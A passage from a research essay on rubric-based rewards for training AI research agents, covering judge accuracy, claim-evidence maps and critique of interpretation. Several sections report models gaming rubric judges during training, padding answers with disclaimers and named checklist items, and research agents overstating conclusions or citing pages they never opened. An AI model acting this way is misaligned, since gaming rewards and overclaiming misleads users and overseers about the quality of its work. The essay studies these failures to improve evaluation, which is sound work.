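*R* = 0.5*R*<sub>rubric</sub> + 0.2*R*<sub>format</sub> + 0.2*R*<sub>citations</sub> + 0.1*R*<sub>search</sub>.

To build the rubric, a model divides a topic into smaller and smaller questions, keeps those it can support with retrieved documents, and turns the answers into criteria. Another model then checks, among other things, that each criterion has support, covers one thing and doesn't repeat another. It revises or drops examples that fall short, which left 9,064 of roughly 10,000. Some criteria are factual and rest on documents, while others are logical and concern comparison, synthesis or reasoning. The judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4, so this rubric does allow partial credit.

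If logical criteria made up a fifth of the rubric's weight, their nominal weight in the whole reward would be 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. Even if they made up the entire rubric, their weight would be only 0.5. Under this reward, the agent's report on the 3-point gain would score 0.90 if it got 0.80 on the ten-item rubric and full marks for everything else.

These weights may overstate the role of format. The developers first trained the model on 200 examples of how to use the search tools and lay out a report. If its later reports all follow the format, that part of the reward cancels out, as the calculation of effective weights showed. Citations also deserve a good deal of weight when the task is to summarise existing documents. The same formula would be much harder to defend for an agent that runs experiments and interprets the results.

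### Testing the measure against experts' preferences

Designers could discover that a rubric lacks something important by comparing its scores with expert judgment. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) examines how designers make this comparison. For six of the twelve benchmarks it lists, the designers showed people two or more reports on the same question, asked which they preferred, and compared the answers with the automatic scores.

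Hwang and colleagues tested this method on ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer-science questions that people had asked research tools. Its score is the average of four measures: how many of the expected points a report covers, how many paragraphs are relevant, how many citations support their claims, and how many claims are fully supported by their citations. Half of the score therefore concerns citations, and no separate measure covers whether the report's conclusions follow from its evidence.

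Pairs of experts made the same choice between two reports only 55% of the time, with ties allowed, and the automatic score agreed with the experts 51.6% of the time. The benchmark matched the experts better when ranking whole systems, with a correlation of 0.40 (1 means an identical order), than on individual comparisons, where the correlation was 0.25. The correlation for whole systems rose to 0.70 when one system, whose reports the researchers had reformatted, was left out.

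Experts' overall preferences are also a poor test of whether each measure works. In a smaller test with 60 comparisons, the score for coverage matched the experts' overall preferences 25% of the time and their ratings of coverage 58% of the time. A benchmark with no measure of interpretation could still rank systems well if the systems that cite carefully also tend to reason carefully, and comparing its rankings with overall preferences wouldn't reveal the missing measure.

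This is a bigger problem for training than for ranking products. The reports that GRPO compares all come from one model, so their quality may be quite similar. Hwang and colleagues found that the automatic score agreed with experts 83.7% of the time when comparing the best system with the worst, but only 43.4% of the time when comparing the two systems that experts ranked highest. A measure that reliably separates good systems from bad ones may therefore give a poor signal in training.

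More specialised experts might not resolve this either. The automatic score matched experts' preferences 65.0% of the time on questions they had picked as close to their field, and 57.3% on questions they had written about their own specialty. With so few comparisons, that difference could be due to chance. But the experts also weighed the four measures differently. One preferred reports with good coverage and relevance, while another cared more about whether citations supported the claims, so no single set of weights could match both.

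### One whole rubric against a list

A designer can keep all the criteria but ask for one overall mark instead of adding up separate ones. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches with five models in the RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*. The table gives the average distance between the models' scores and the experts', as a share of the scale, calculated from the report's results for each model. Lower is better.

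| What the models graded | One rubric, one mark | Split criteria | How the criteria were split |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.129 | 0.156 | Weighted sub-criteria |
| Responses to harmful requests | 0.119 | 0.257 | Weighted sub-criteria |
| Answers to biology questions | 0.168 | 0.146 | Yes-or-no list |
| Agents' use of a DNA supplier's software | 0.058 | 0.092 | Yes-or-no list |

Splitting the criteria made the scores less accurate in three of the four tasks. On the biology questions, the list helped three smaller models but not GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o, perhaps because smaller models are worse at applying many criteria at once. Dev and colleagues recommend a single rubric as the default. They consider yes-or-no lists suitable for technical answers with well-defined elements, and they used the weighted sub-criteria for tasks that need more interpretation.

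The comparison doesn't quite show that splitting is bad. A model wrote the sub-criteria, and an algorithm set their weights using 85 artificial examples, so the poor results may come from this procedure. The experts had also given each essay a single overall mark, which favours judges that do the same. The list did better only on the task where each question had its own list of required points. All five models are now old, and none of the tasks involved grading research papers.

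Gunjal and colleagues also got their best overall results when a judge saw the whole rubric and gave one mark from 1 to 10, instead of marking each item separately and adding up the weights. This is possibly because such a judge can consider how the items affect one another. A judge of the agent's report could decide that an accurate table is worth little if the conclusion doesn't follow from it. But to see how much weight the judge gave to interpretation, someone would have to analyse many scores, as Eblen and colleagues did for grant reviewers.

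### Whether splitting makes neglected qualities visible

Supporters of detailed rubrics can reply that a judge asked for one mark, without any criteria, may ignore interpretation completely. If the rubric includes "the conclusion follows from the results", the judge at least has to decide whether it does. The AAAI-26 review system caught far more faults in a paper's story when one stage examined the story separately, which supports this reply.

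Training results support it too. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model to answer medical questions, using a judge's marks as the reward. The model scored 23.9% on a medical benchmark when the judge marked without a rubric, and 32.0% when the judge used a rubric that a model had written without seeing a reference answer. When reference answers were available, the scores were 31.7% without a rubric and 35.9% with one. A rubric helped in both comparisons, even though a single overall mark determined the reward. However, the benchmark also uses rubrics, which may favour models trained on them.

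In another of their experiments, keeping only the "essential" criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, while removing the labels that showed the judge how important each criterion was raised it to 38.8%. These differences are small, but they suggest that leaving criteria out can do more harm than failing to rank them. In a research rubric, including criteria for interpretation may matter more than weighting them exactly.

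The defence is convincing as long as the interpretive criteria stay on the list. A long list can also give false confidence, because someone who sees a score of 0.80 and eight ticks may assume that the judge examined everything important. Starace and colleagues assume that a submission has met a requirement if it meets all the items under it. This is reasonable for code, because a judge can inspect the parts of a program separately, but it fails for a report that lists every limitation and then ignores them all in its abstract.

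Designers can therefore split only the checkable work into small items, keep a few interpretive questions whole, and set each group's weight before counting the items. Starace and colleagues expect more reliable judges to need less splitting, which should make this approach easier over time. It would still take more work than a list of quick checks, because a judge has to read the whole report to decide whether its claims go too far.

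## What an agent learns from a reward built this way

The fifth premise is that training on such scores amplifies the imbalance, so an agent improves at the checkable parts but hardly at all at interpretation. Researchers have tested something close to this by training models on rubric scores and then grading their output by another method. If the two grades differ, either the judge misapplied the rubric or the rubric left something out.

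### When the judge is wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues separated these two causes. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Every 25 steps, their panel of three leading models scored the answers with the same rubrics, but the panel's scores weren't used in training. Any gap between the judge's score and the panel's therefore came from differences in how the judge and panel applied the rubric.

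To track this gap, they looked at the criteria that the judge credited at one checkpoint but not at the one before. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel models reject:

exploitation rate = Σ *w*<sub>k</sub>*N*<sub>k</sub>*J*<sub>k</sub> / Σ *w*<sub>k</sub>*N*<sub>k</sub>,

where *N*<sub>k</sub> is 1 if the judge newly credits criterion *k*, and *J*<sub>k</sub> is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the judge newly credits four equally weighted criteria and the panel rejects one, the rate is 25%.

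With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Training larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, didn't prevent the rise with the weak judge, as their medical rate also went up by about 25 points.

Some of the strong judge's apparent errors may be the panel's mistakes, because both matched human experts' verdicts about equally well. The weak judge's rising rate may also exaggerate the change. A criterion that the model loses at one checkpoint and regains at the next counts as new. Once real progress slows, these borderline cases make up more of the total.

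But a separate test confirms that the weak judge did harm. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions with rubrics written by doctors, the model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. The model trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316.

### When the rubric leaves something out

A stronger judge did not solve the whole problem. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the answers of the model trained with that judge on 86% of medical questions. Without the rubrics, it preferred the original model's answers on 78%. On a scale from 1 to 7, its rating for completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63 after training, but its ratings fell for factual correctness (4.85 to 4.00), relevance (5.91 to 4.82) and concision (5.71 to 2.80).

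The panel's instructions probably contributed to this reversal. Panelists were supposed to rate an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. The scale for factual correctness also counted errors without adjusting for length, and the trained model's answers were nearly three times as long. As the model satisfied more of the criteria about what to include, its answers tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false did not tend to rise.

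The rubrics gave the model a strong incentive to write more, because about 90% of their weight was for things an answer should contain and under 9% was for things it should avoid.

| What the criterion requires | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists items, such as symptoms | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
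| Has a suitable style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Avoids something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |

The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which a model can attach to almost any answer. The trained model may have learned largely what to include in an answer. The panel scored the original model's answers at 0.75 when its prompt included the medical criteria. Without the criteria in its prompt, the model trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38.

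Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration once and did not vary the rubrics, so their results can't show that the missing penalties caused the decline.

### How extras make up for a missed decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal and looks for its cause by changing how the reward combines the criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and used HealthBench to score its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is measured by detailed criteria for each question, and appropriateness by a separate set of criteria that doctors agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

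When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria. One criterion required that the reply not bury the referral in verbose text.

How far appropriateness falls depends on the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced these scores, agrees with doctors almost as well as doctors agree with one another. But when the judge came from the same family as the training judge, appropriateness fell by only 8 points.

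The researchers blame adding up separately scored criteria, which lets easy points make up for a missed decision. They showed this before any training by editing the original model's answers to 300 clinical questions. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, so an answer with both changes could score higher than the original.

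Their alternative is protocol-level rubrics, which group 20 to 30 criteria into two to five stages of a clinical protocol, such as ruling out an emergency. An answer earns a stage's weight only if it meets every criterion in that stage. Each stage also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the credit whatever else the answer contains.

Suppose a bundle of four equally weighted criteria requires the agent's report on the 3-point gain to state the number of runs, give a margin of error, list a limitation and make only claims that fit the evidence. Suppose also that the agent meets each of the first three with probability 0.9 and the last with probability 0.05, all independently. Raising one of these probabilities by 0.1 changes the expected reward by the following amounts, given as shares of the bundle's weight.

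| What improves | Points added up | All four required |
|---|---|---|
| One of the easy criteria | 0.025 | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.004 |
| Claims that fit the evidence | 0.025 | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.073 |

Bundling makes the neglected criterion the most valuable one to improve, but it also makes success rare. Only 3.6% of reports would meet all four criteria, so about three-quarters of groups of eight would contain no such report, and in those groups the bundle would have no effect on the update. When the researchers put all the medical criteria into one bundle, about two-thirds of the groups had identical rewards.

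They also tested other explanations for the fall in appropriateness:

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Points added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Points added up, half the maximum length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Points added up, critical criteria count triple | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Points added up, plus one criterion for a focused answer | 33.7 | 34.2 |
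| Same criteria, bundled word for word | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Protocol-level rubrics | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Protocol-level rubrics, plus the criterion for a focused answer | 35.3 | 43.1 |

Shorter answers hardly helped, and neither did tripling the weight of the critical criteria, so designers who want to protect interpretation may need to do more than give it extra weight. Bundling the same criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss, which is good evidence that adding up points causes some of it. One overall mark did as well as protocol-level rubrics, so it is not essential to require an answer to meet every criterion in a bundle.

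The criterion for a focused answer recovered nearly as much appropriateness as bundling did, which supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that the rubrics left something out. Both explanations seem partly right, since combining the two repairs worked best. Even then, appropriateness stayed 11 points below the original model's, perhaps because the model could still make up for failing one bundle by earning points in another.

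Using the rubrics only to select training examples did no such harm. Fine-tuning the same model on existing answers, each with the highest rubric score of six, raised appropriateness to 66.3.

### Repairs for other weaknesses

A rubric that never changes lets a model reuse the same trick, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary to satisfy the criterion "well-organized". *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly leaves some criteria out of the reward at each step, usually 30% or 50% of them. All answers to the same question are graded on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable.

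They trained models with GPT-4o mini as the judge and checked the results with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they dropped half the criteria, their largest model averaged 57.4% on science questions late in training, compared with 50.4% when they dropped none. In medicine, it averaged 30.1% with dropout and 28.2% without. The best scores during training differed less, so dropout mainly slowed the later decline.

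Some of the science criteria concerned comparisons, limitations and impact, which are closer to interpretation than most of what these experiments measured. With dropout, the largest model met 55.9% of the criteria on comparisons at the end of the experiment, versus 41.9% without it. The figures were 64.8% and 52.4% for limitations, and 58.0% and 48.9% for impact. Criteria that asked for examples gained only 4 points. But in a model half the size, the same dropout rate changed the results for comparisons, limitations and impact by less than 3 points. The team ran most configurations only once and did not report these scores by type before training, so it is unclear whether interpretation had declined more than the rest.

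Dropout doesn't change the rubric's wording, so it can't add a missing criterion. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for such gaps before training. One model writes a response that passes every criterion but has a serious defect, and a separate judge confirms the defect. Another model then revises the rubric until the response fails. For example, a rubric that only checks whether an answer names the capital of France would pass one that names Paris but places it in Asia.

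After up to seven rounds of this, the rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics a model wrote in one go. The average number of criteria barely changed. Models trained on the revised rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, though the training questions came from ordinary chats. For the agent's report, the method could expose a rubric that rewards every caveat and ignores the overclaim in the abstract, but only if the judge that confirms defects can detect overclaiming. The reward is still the share of criteria that a response meets, so easy points can make up for a missed decision.

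A model can also develop tricks during training that nobody foresaw. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to search the web and scientific papers and write reports with citations. During training, another model compared the agent's reports and added criteria for strengths and faults that the rubric didn't yet cover. For example, it could add a penalty for copying sources word for word to score well on citations. These evolving rubrics improved average performance by up to 2 points over fixed ones.

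Shao and colleagues limit the number of added criteria by removing those on which all the reports score the same and keeping those with the largest spread. If every report overclaimed, an added criterion against overclaiming would be removed, and the first report to avoid overclaiming would earn nothing for it unless the model wrote the criterion again. The dropout experiments give another reason for caution about selecting by spread, since giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most lowered the medical average to 27.0%, below that of ordinary training. But the rubrics in those experiments were fixed, whereas Shao and colleagues keep adding new criteria.

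### Learning what the rubric lists

These experiments show that training on a rubric can make answers worse, but most of them don't test whether it favours checkable parts over interpretive ones. Only DR Tulu did research; the other models just answered questions. Factual correctness was one of the qualities that declined, which is also a problem for the fifth premise, because anyone with good references can check it. Only 3.6% of the rubrics' weight was for containing no errors. The models seem to have learned what the rubrics listed, whether or not what they left out was easy to check.

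The science results in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* are further evidence against blaming checkability. The science criteria included verifiable requirements, such as deriving a threshold energy from a particular formula. Merely naming an item left the reward unchanged for 195 of 300 science answers, compared with 37 of 300 medical ones. On the same four general criteria, appropriateness fell by 11.2 points in science and 28.9 in medicine, so demanding but checkable criteria may have limited the damage. However, the science rubrics were also much shorter and included penalties, which could also explain the difference. In creative and other writing, appropriateness rose by 16 points even though the reward simply added up the criteria.

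DR Tulu comes closest to supporting the premise. In one comparison, Shao and colleagues trained an early version of the agent for 500 steps on fixed rubrics that a model wrote after a web search. Its score on ScholarQA-CS2, where citations account for half the marks, rose from 73.4 to 82.8. Scores on three other benchmarks changed by less than 2 points, and two of them fell. But the training questions in this comparison were all about scientific literature, which may explain the result just as well. In the main training run, with evolving rubrics and many more steps, scores on all four benchmarks rose by 6 to 16 points.

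If a rubric has lost most of its interpretive criteria, an agent that learns only what is listed will neglect interpretation. The remedy would be to restore those criteria, but if judges can't apply them reliably, the agent may learn to satisfy the judge without interpreting its results any better.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would be to train an agent that runs its own experiments and measure how well it interprets the results before and after training. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Goel and colleagues trained a model to write research plans, which have no results to interpret.

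Developers of research agents are using the kind of reward that needs testing. *Dr.Credit* (2026) describes a reward for these agents that is a weighted average of criteria, with no negative weights. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats covering all the criteria as the main difficulty in research tasks.

The experiment could use small machine-learning studies whose correct conclusions the experimenters already know from testing each training method with hundreds of seeds. Some of the methods would make no difference. For each study, the experimenters would write ten checkable and ten interpretive criteria, pairing each checkable criterion with an interpretive one that the untrained agent meets about as often. A random half of each kind would go into the reward, with equal effective weights, and the agent would never be scored on the rest during training.

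One version of the experiment would use an ordinary model judge, and another would give the judge the correct conclusion. Experts who didn't know which agent had written a report would then grade reports on new studies against all twenty criteria.

If agents learn whatever the rubric lists, the listed criteria, both checkable and interpretive, should improve more than the unlisted ones. If checkability also matters, the listed checkable criteria should improve more than the listed interpretive ones. If that difference disappears when the judge is given the correct conclusion, the judge's errors caused it. If it remains, interpretation is probably harder for the agent to learn even from accurate scores.

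Another version could use *DEEPRUBRIC*'s reward, in which format, citations and search carry half the weight. This would show how much interpretation worsens when the rubric is only part of the reward.

The main comparison would take a lot of compute but is feasible. At one GPU-hour per report, 500 studies with 16 reports each would take 8,000 GPU-hours, not counting training. Repeating this for two kinds of judge and three seeds would bring the total to 48,000, less than twice the 27,000 that Shao and colleagues used for DR Tulu's final run.

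## Grading by matching each claim to its evidence

A grader who doesn't know the correct conclusion can still judge which conclusions the evidence supports. One way is to make a claim–evidence map, a table that lists each claim in a report, the results offered for it, and whether those results are enough to support it.

### A map of the 3-point gain

The grader first lists the report's claims, including those in the title and abstract, which have the most readers, and then classifies them, because different kinds of claim need different evidence. A descriptive claim, about what happened, needs only accurate records. A causal claim needs a comparison that rules out other causes, including chance. A general claim covers cases that nobody tested, so it needs results from a good variety of cases. An evaluative claim, such as that a result is "substantial" or "promising", needs a standard to compare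 the result with.

The grader then attaches the relevant results to each claim, judges whether they suffice, and writes down the strongest claim they would support. Finally, the grader scores the gap between that claim and the one in the report by counting the unsupported steps between the results and the report's claim. These steps are much like the broken links between building blocks in Dycke and Gurevych's model. The table shows this grading for the agent's report, supposing that its abstract also calls the gain "substantial".

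| Claim | Type | Results offered | Are they enough? | Strongest claim they support | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model scored 30% without the method and 33% with it | Descriptive | Logs of one run each | Yes | The same claim | 0 |
| The method raises accuracy on AIME 2024 | Causal | The same two runs | No: the gain may be chance | The model solved one more problem in the run with the method | 1 |
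| The method improves reasoning | General | The same two runs | No: the gain may be chance, and one contest is too little | The model solved one more problem in the run with the method | 2 |
| The gain is substantial | Evaluative | The same two runs | No: the gain may be chance, and the report compares it with no other method's | The model solved one more problem in the run with the method | 2 |

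All four claims rest on the same two runs, which a grader can easily overlook when the abstract and the table are pages apart. If the agent repeated the comparison with enough seeds and still found the gain, the gaps would fall to 0, 0, 1 and 1. To close the remaining two gaps, the agent would have to run other tests or claim less in the abstract.

### Claims and evidence on review forms

Some journals and conferences already ask reviewers for the central judgment in such a map. The most important question in the *Acceptance Criteria* of TMLR, a machine-learning journal, is whether accurate and convincing evidence supports a paper's claims. Reviewers answer yes or no and explain why. If the evidence falls short, authors can run more experiments or reduce their claims.

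TMLR also asks whether some of its readers would be interested in the findings. It tells reviewers not to reject a paper for lacking novelty or impact, so an accurate paper with modest claims can be accepted. But requiring some interest limits how far authors can narrow their claims. The agent could cut its report down to the claim that a model once solved one more problem, which the evidence fully supports, but few people would want to read it.

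The review form for ICML (2025), another large machine-learning conference, had a separate section on claims and evidence. Reviewers had to name any claims that lacked clear and convincing evidence. They also had to say which proofs, experimental designs and supplementary material they had checked. Unlike counts of reviewers' comments, these answers could show what human reviewers look at, though reviewers may exaggerate how much they checked.

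The ICML (2026) form dropped this section. Reviewers now rate soundness from 1 to 4, which includes how well the central claims are supported, and rate significance separately. A reviewer who likes the experiments but thinks the abstract overclaims has to combine both opinions in one number, although the written comments can explain them. ICLR also tells reviewers to consider whether a paper supports its claims.

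The biology journal eLife separates the two judgments more visibly. According to eLife's *Exploring AI’s potential for improving research engagement*, each reviewed article comes with an assessment of the significance of its findings and the strength of its evidence. Editors and reviewers choose from fixed terms for each, from "useful" to "landmark" for significance and from "inadequate" to "exceptional" for evidence. Readers can see when a finding is "important" but its evidence is "incomplete", which a single score would not show.

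NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, asks authors in the first item of its checklist whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope. James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *RIGOURATE* that reviewers still have to check by hand whether the evidence is sufficient.

No one seems to have published a comparison of how often reviewers catch overclaims with and without such questions. ICML's change to its review form makes one possible, since the reviews of accepted papers are public. But ICML also replaced its 2025 ban on reviewers using AI with a more flexible policy in 2026, so it would be hard to tell which change caused any difference.

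### Where an AI scientist's statements fail

Matching claims to evidence is most useful if the claims that take judgment are also the ones most likely to be wrong. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in their AI system of the same name, which spends up to 12 hours analysing a dataset and searching the literature before it writes its reports. They took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to test each one with their own analysis or literature search. The experts didn't see the code or papers that Kosmos had relied on. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

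| Basis of the statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Published literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

The last figure is rough because there were only 19 synthesis statements (95% confidence interval about 36% to 77%). The difference between synthesis and data analysis is still unlikely to be due to chance alone, though three reports are a small sample. The overall accuracy of 79.4% hides this difference because fewer than one in five statements was a synthesis.

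Mitchener and colleagues think the likely reason is that Kosmos confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. Their evaluators also noticed that it tends to make claims that are too strong.

In one run, Kosmos analysed the brains of mice whose bodies had cooled. It found more of certain nucleotides, which cells use to store energy and build DNA, and less of the substances that cells recycle into them. It concluded that the cells were recycling more nucleotides, which agreed with the original study by human researchers. But it also tried to rule out that the cells were making more nucleotides from scratch. Mitchener and colleagues explain that the data can't settle this, because the measurements show only how much of each substance was present, not how fast cells were producing it. In a map, the claim about making nucleotides from scratch would be a causal claim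 with only descriptive results beside it.

Mapping a whole report takes a lot of work because a typical Kosmos report has three or four main discoveries with about 25 claims each. Mitchener and colleagues know of no automatic method that reliably judges whether such claims are accurate, new and significant.

### Maps drawn up by machine

Software can already do parts of the job. The Transmitter's *The next unit of science* describes OpenEval, which extracted nearly 2 million claims from about 16,000 eLife papers and had an AI evaluate them. The AI covered 93% of the claims in a paper, while human reviewers covered 68% on average. The two agreed 81% of the time, but this may not mean much if both accepted most claims. *Science should be machine-readable*, the preprint behind the system, proposes publishing data and results in a machine-readable form and handling new ideas separately. This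 would make results easier to check, but someone would still have to judge whether they support the ideas.

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) checks claims throughout an AI-written report, including those without a citation. If a sentence has no citation, a model looks for earlier sentences that it depends on and uses their citations. The system sorts claims into six types and verifies only the three for which it can find a source. It doesn't verify recaps, claims that need no citation, or claims with no identifiable source. These do lower a separate score for how much of the report is backed by evidence. A report's overall conclusion could easily fall into one of the unverified types.

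Their system found over 90% of the claims that people had identified in two reports, but it was less good at verifying them. People had judged 82 of 87 claims to be supported by their sources. The version that Han and colleagues chose for its low cost agreed with them 77% of the time, so it must have wrongly rejected at least 15 supported claims. A program that marked every claim as supported would have agreed 94% of the time. The system did better, at 88.5%, on a test with claims that the researchers had made false by reversing their meaning or changing a number. But a claim that goes slightly too far is harder to spot than these outright errors.

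Good sourcing also doesn't guarantee good reasoning. When Claude Opus 4.5 could search the web, its score for information integrity rose from 2.27 to 7.03 out of 10, while its score for analytical soundness fell from 5.48 to 5.13. GPT-5 and Qwen3 showed the same pattern.

James and colleagues deal with overclaiming more directly. Their system compares claims in a paper's abstract and introduction with evidence in the rest of the paper, then scores each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). To test it, they rewrote a claim but left the evidence unchanged. The claim came from a paper on how training changes embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent sentences.

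| Version of the claim | Score |
|---|---|
| The researchers formally prove that training makes embeddings converge at the origin | 0.85 |
| Embeddings consistently move inward, which clarifies under-represented regions | 0.6 |
| Embeddings move toward the origin, and more areas are now better defined | 0.2 |
| Movement toward the origin seems to be one of several things that organise the embeddings | 0.1 |

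The first version is an easy case because anyone can see that the paper contains no formal proof. The others take more judgment.

Eight models scored the full dataset of 10,641 claims. On a sample of 30 claims, their scores agreed fairly well with those of two human experts (alpha 0.62). A small model trained on this data produced scores that correlated at 0.65 with the reference scores, but those were themselves averages of other models' scores. The correlation was 0.59 when the model was trained only on text, so figures and tables helped. *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (2026) describes a system that reads only prose, so it couldn't check the agent's claim against the table.

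### Looking for evidence on both sides

James and colleagues' system looks for evidence that supports a claim, while Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, also look for evidence against it. They extract the main conclusions from an AI-written report, then send two agents through the sources it cites. One collects support for each conclusion, and the other collects anything that limits or contradicts it. The system groups the evidence by topic so that a judge can compare the two sets on each topic. The judge then scores each conclusion from 1 (no overstatement) to 5, and the researchers treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading.

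The table gives the share of conclusions with such scores, as a range over four sets of questions.

| Research agent | Materially overstated conclusions |
|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 with web search | 25–27% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 with web search | 23–32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 45–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 46–60% |
| QUEST | 55–73% |
| DR Tulu | 59–69% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

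Shao and colleagues trained the agent DR Tulu on evolving rubrics. Its result doesn't show that this training caused overclaiming, because nobody measured the model the same way beforehand.

These shares may be too high. When two people scored 73 of the conclusions, one agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more. The two people gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 96% of the time. So a map doesn't remove disagreement about interpretation, but it may keep most disagreements small.

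Some of the overstated conclusions combined claims that each had support. One report recommended three ways to cut the computing that a model needs and concluded that together they would keep even very large models fast. Each method can save computing in some settings, but none of the cited sources had tested the combination. A grader who checked the three claims separately would find nothing wrong, so a map of claims to evidence also needs a row for the combined claim.

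Agents often overclaimed without having read their sources. On one set of questions, Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Sonnet 5 opened only 2%. Singha Roy and colleagues tried giving the agents the full documents, instructions to match their claims to the evidence, or both.

| What the agent received | Overstated conclusions, Luna | Overstated conclusions, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
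| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

This is good evidence that agents can claim less when asked, provided they have the evidence in front of them. It is less clear that their reports became more useful. One report on how AI systems can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones recommended flexible protection of old knowledge over permanent freezing, and the judge gave this a 4. The rewritten version said that either approach could work, and got a perfect 1. Singha Roy and colleagues describe the takeaway as unchanged, but the agent had replaced a recommendation with a list of options.

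An agent trained on such a score might learn to make only safe, empty claims. Writing down the strongest supported claim guards against this, because the grader can then also mark a report down for claiming less than its evidence allows.

Another experiment suggests that the collected evidence is useful in itself. When agents used it to revise their reports, scores on expert-written rubrics rose by 4.4 points for Luna and 12.0 for Sonnet 5. Revising without new material added about 1 point or less. The revised reports were two to three times as long as the originals, which may have helped them meet more criteria. But revising with the full documents also produced much longer reports and raised scores no more than revising with the map did, so the map seems to have contained most of their useful material.

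### What a map can miss

With a map, the grader knows where to look but not how much evidence is enough, so the grader still needs to know how much AIME scores vary. Expert notes could help. When Han and colleagues gave model judges notes on what a good report on each topic must cover, the correlation between the judges' scores and experts' ratings rose from 0.62 to 0.75.

If nobody extracts a claim, it never gets matched to its evidence. *Tracking claim changes from preprint to publication across 72,644 biomedical studies* (2026) used a model to extract the main claims from both versions of each paper and compare them. The model agreed fairly well with people about how much the claims had changed (kappa 0.67). But a reviewer on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, found no measure of whether the model and the people had extracted the same claims.

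Maps also miss evidence that the report should have included, such as a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning. Even Singha Roy and colleagues' sceptical agent searches only the documents that the report cites. Maps also don't show whether the question was worth asking. Mitchener and colleagues likewise note that their own accuracy figures don't show whether Kosmos chose the analyses most likely to lead to interesting findings.

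Splitting claims too finely can bring back the imbalance that the map was meant to correct, as it does in rubrics. *PaperTrail* (2026), a tool for tracing answers about research papers back to their sources, prompts its model to extract verifiable claims that can't be divided further. This works well for numbers, but "the gain is substantial" might not qualify as a claim. In the agent's map, one claim in four (25%) has enough evidence. If the twelve accurate numbers in the table were counted as separate claims, the same report would score 12 out of 15 (80%). A grader can prevent this by putting the whole table in one row and scoring the report by the largest gap between a claim in its title or abstract and the evidence for that claim.

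## Critique aimed at the interpretation

Since a claim–evidence map can't show that an experiment is missing, a grader can also act as a critic who starts from the results and asks what else they might mean. The critic takes the numbers as correct and criticises only the interpretation. The critic can be a second person, a second model, or the same model in a separate pass. The AAAI-26 review system's separate story stage worked well, which is a good reason to keep this task separate.

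### Four questions about the 3-point gain

The critic asks what else could explain the results, how far they generalise, what the report left out, and what would change the conclusion. The table shows how a well-informed critic might answer these questions about the agent's report. The right-hand column lists what would change the conclusion.

| Question | Critic's answer | What would change the conclusion |
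|---|---|---|
| What else could explain the results? | Luck, since the gain is one problem in one run. The method may also have taught the model to write answers in a form that the marking program accepts. | At least ten runs with different seeds, and marking the answers by hand |
| How far do they generalise? | To one small model and one mathematics contest | Tests of other models on other kinds of reasoning |
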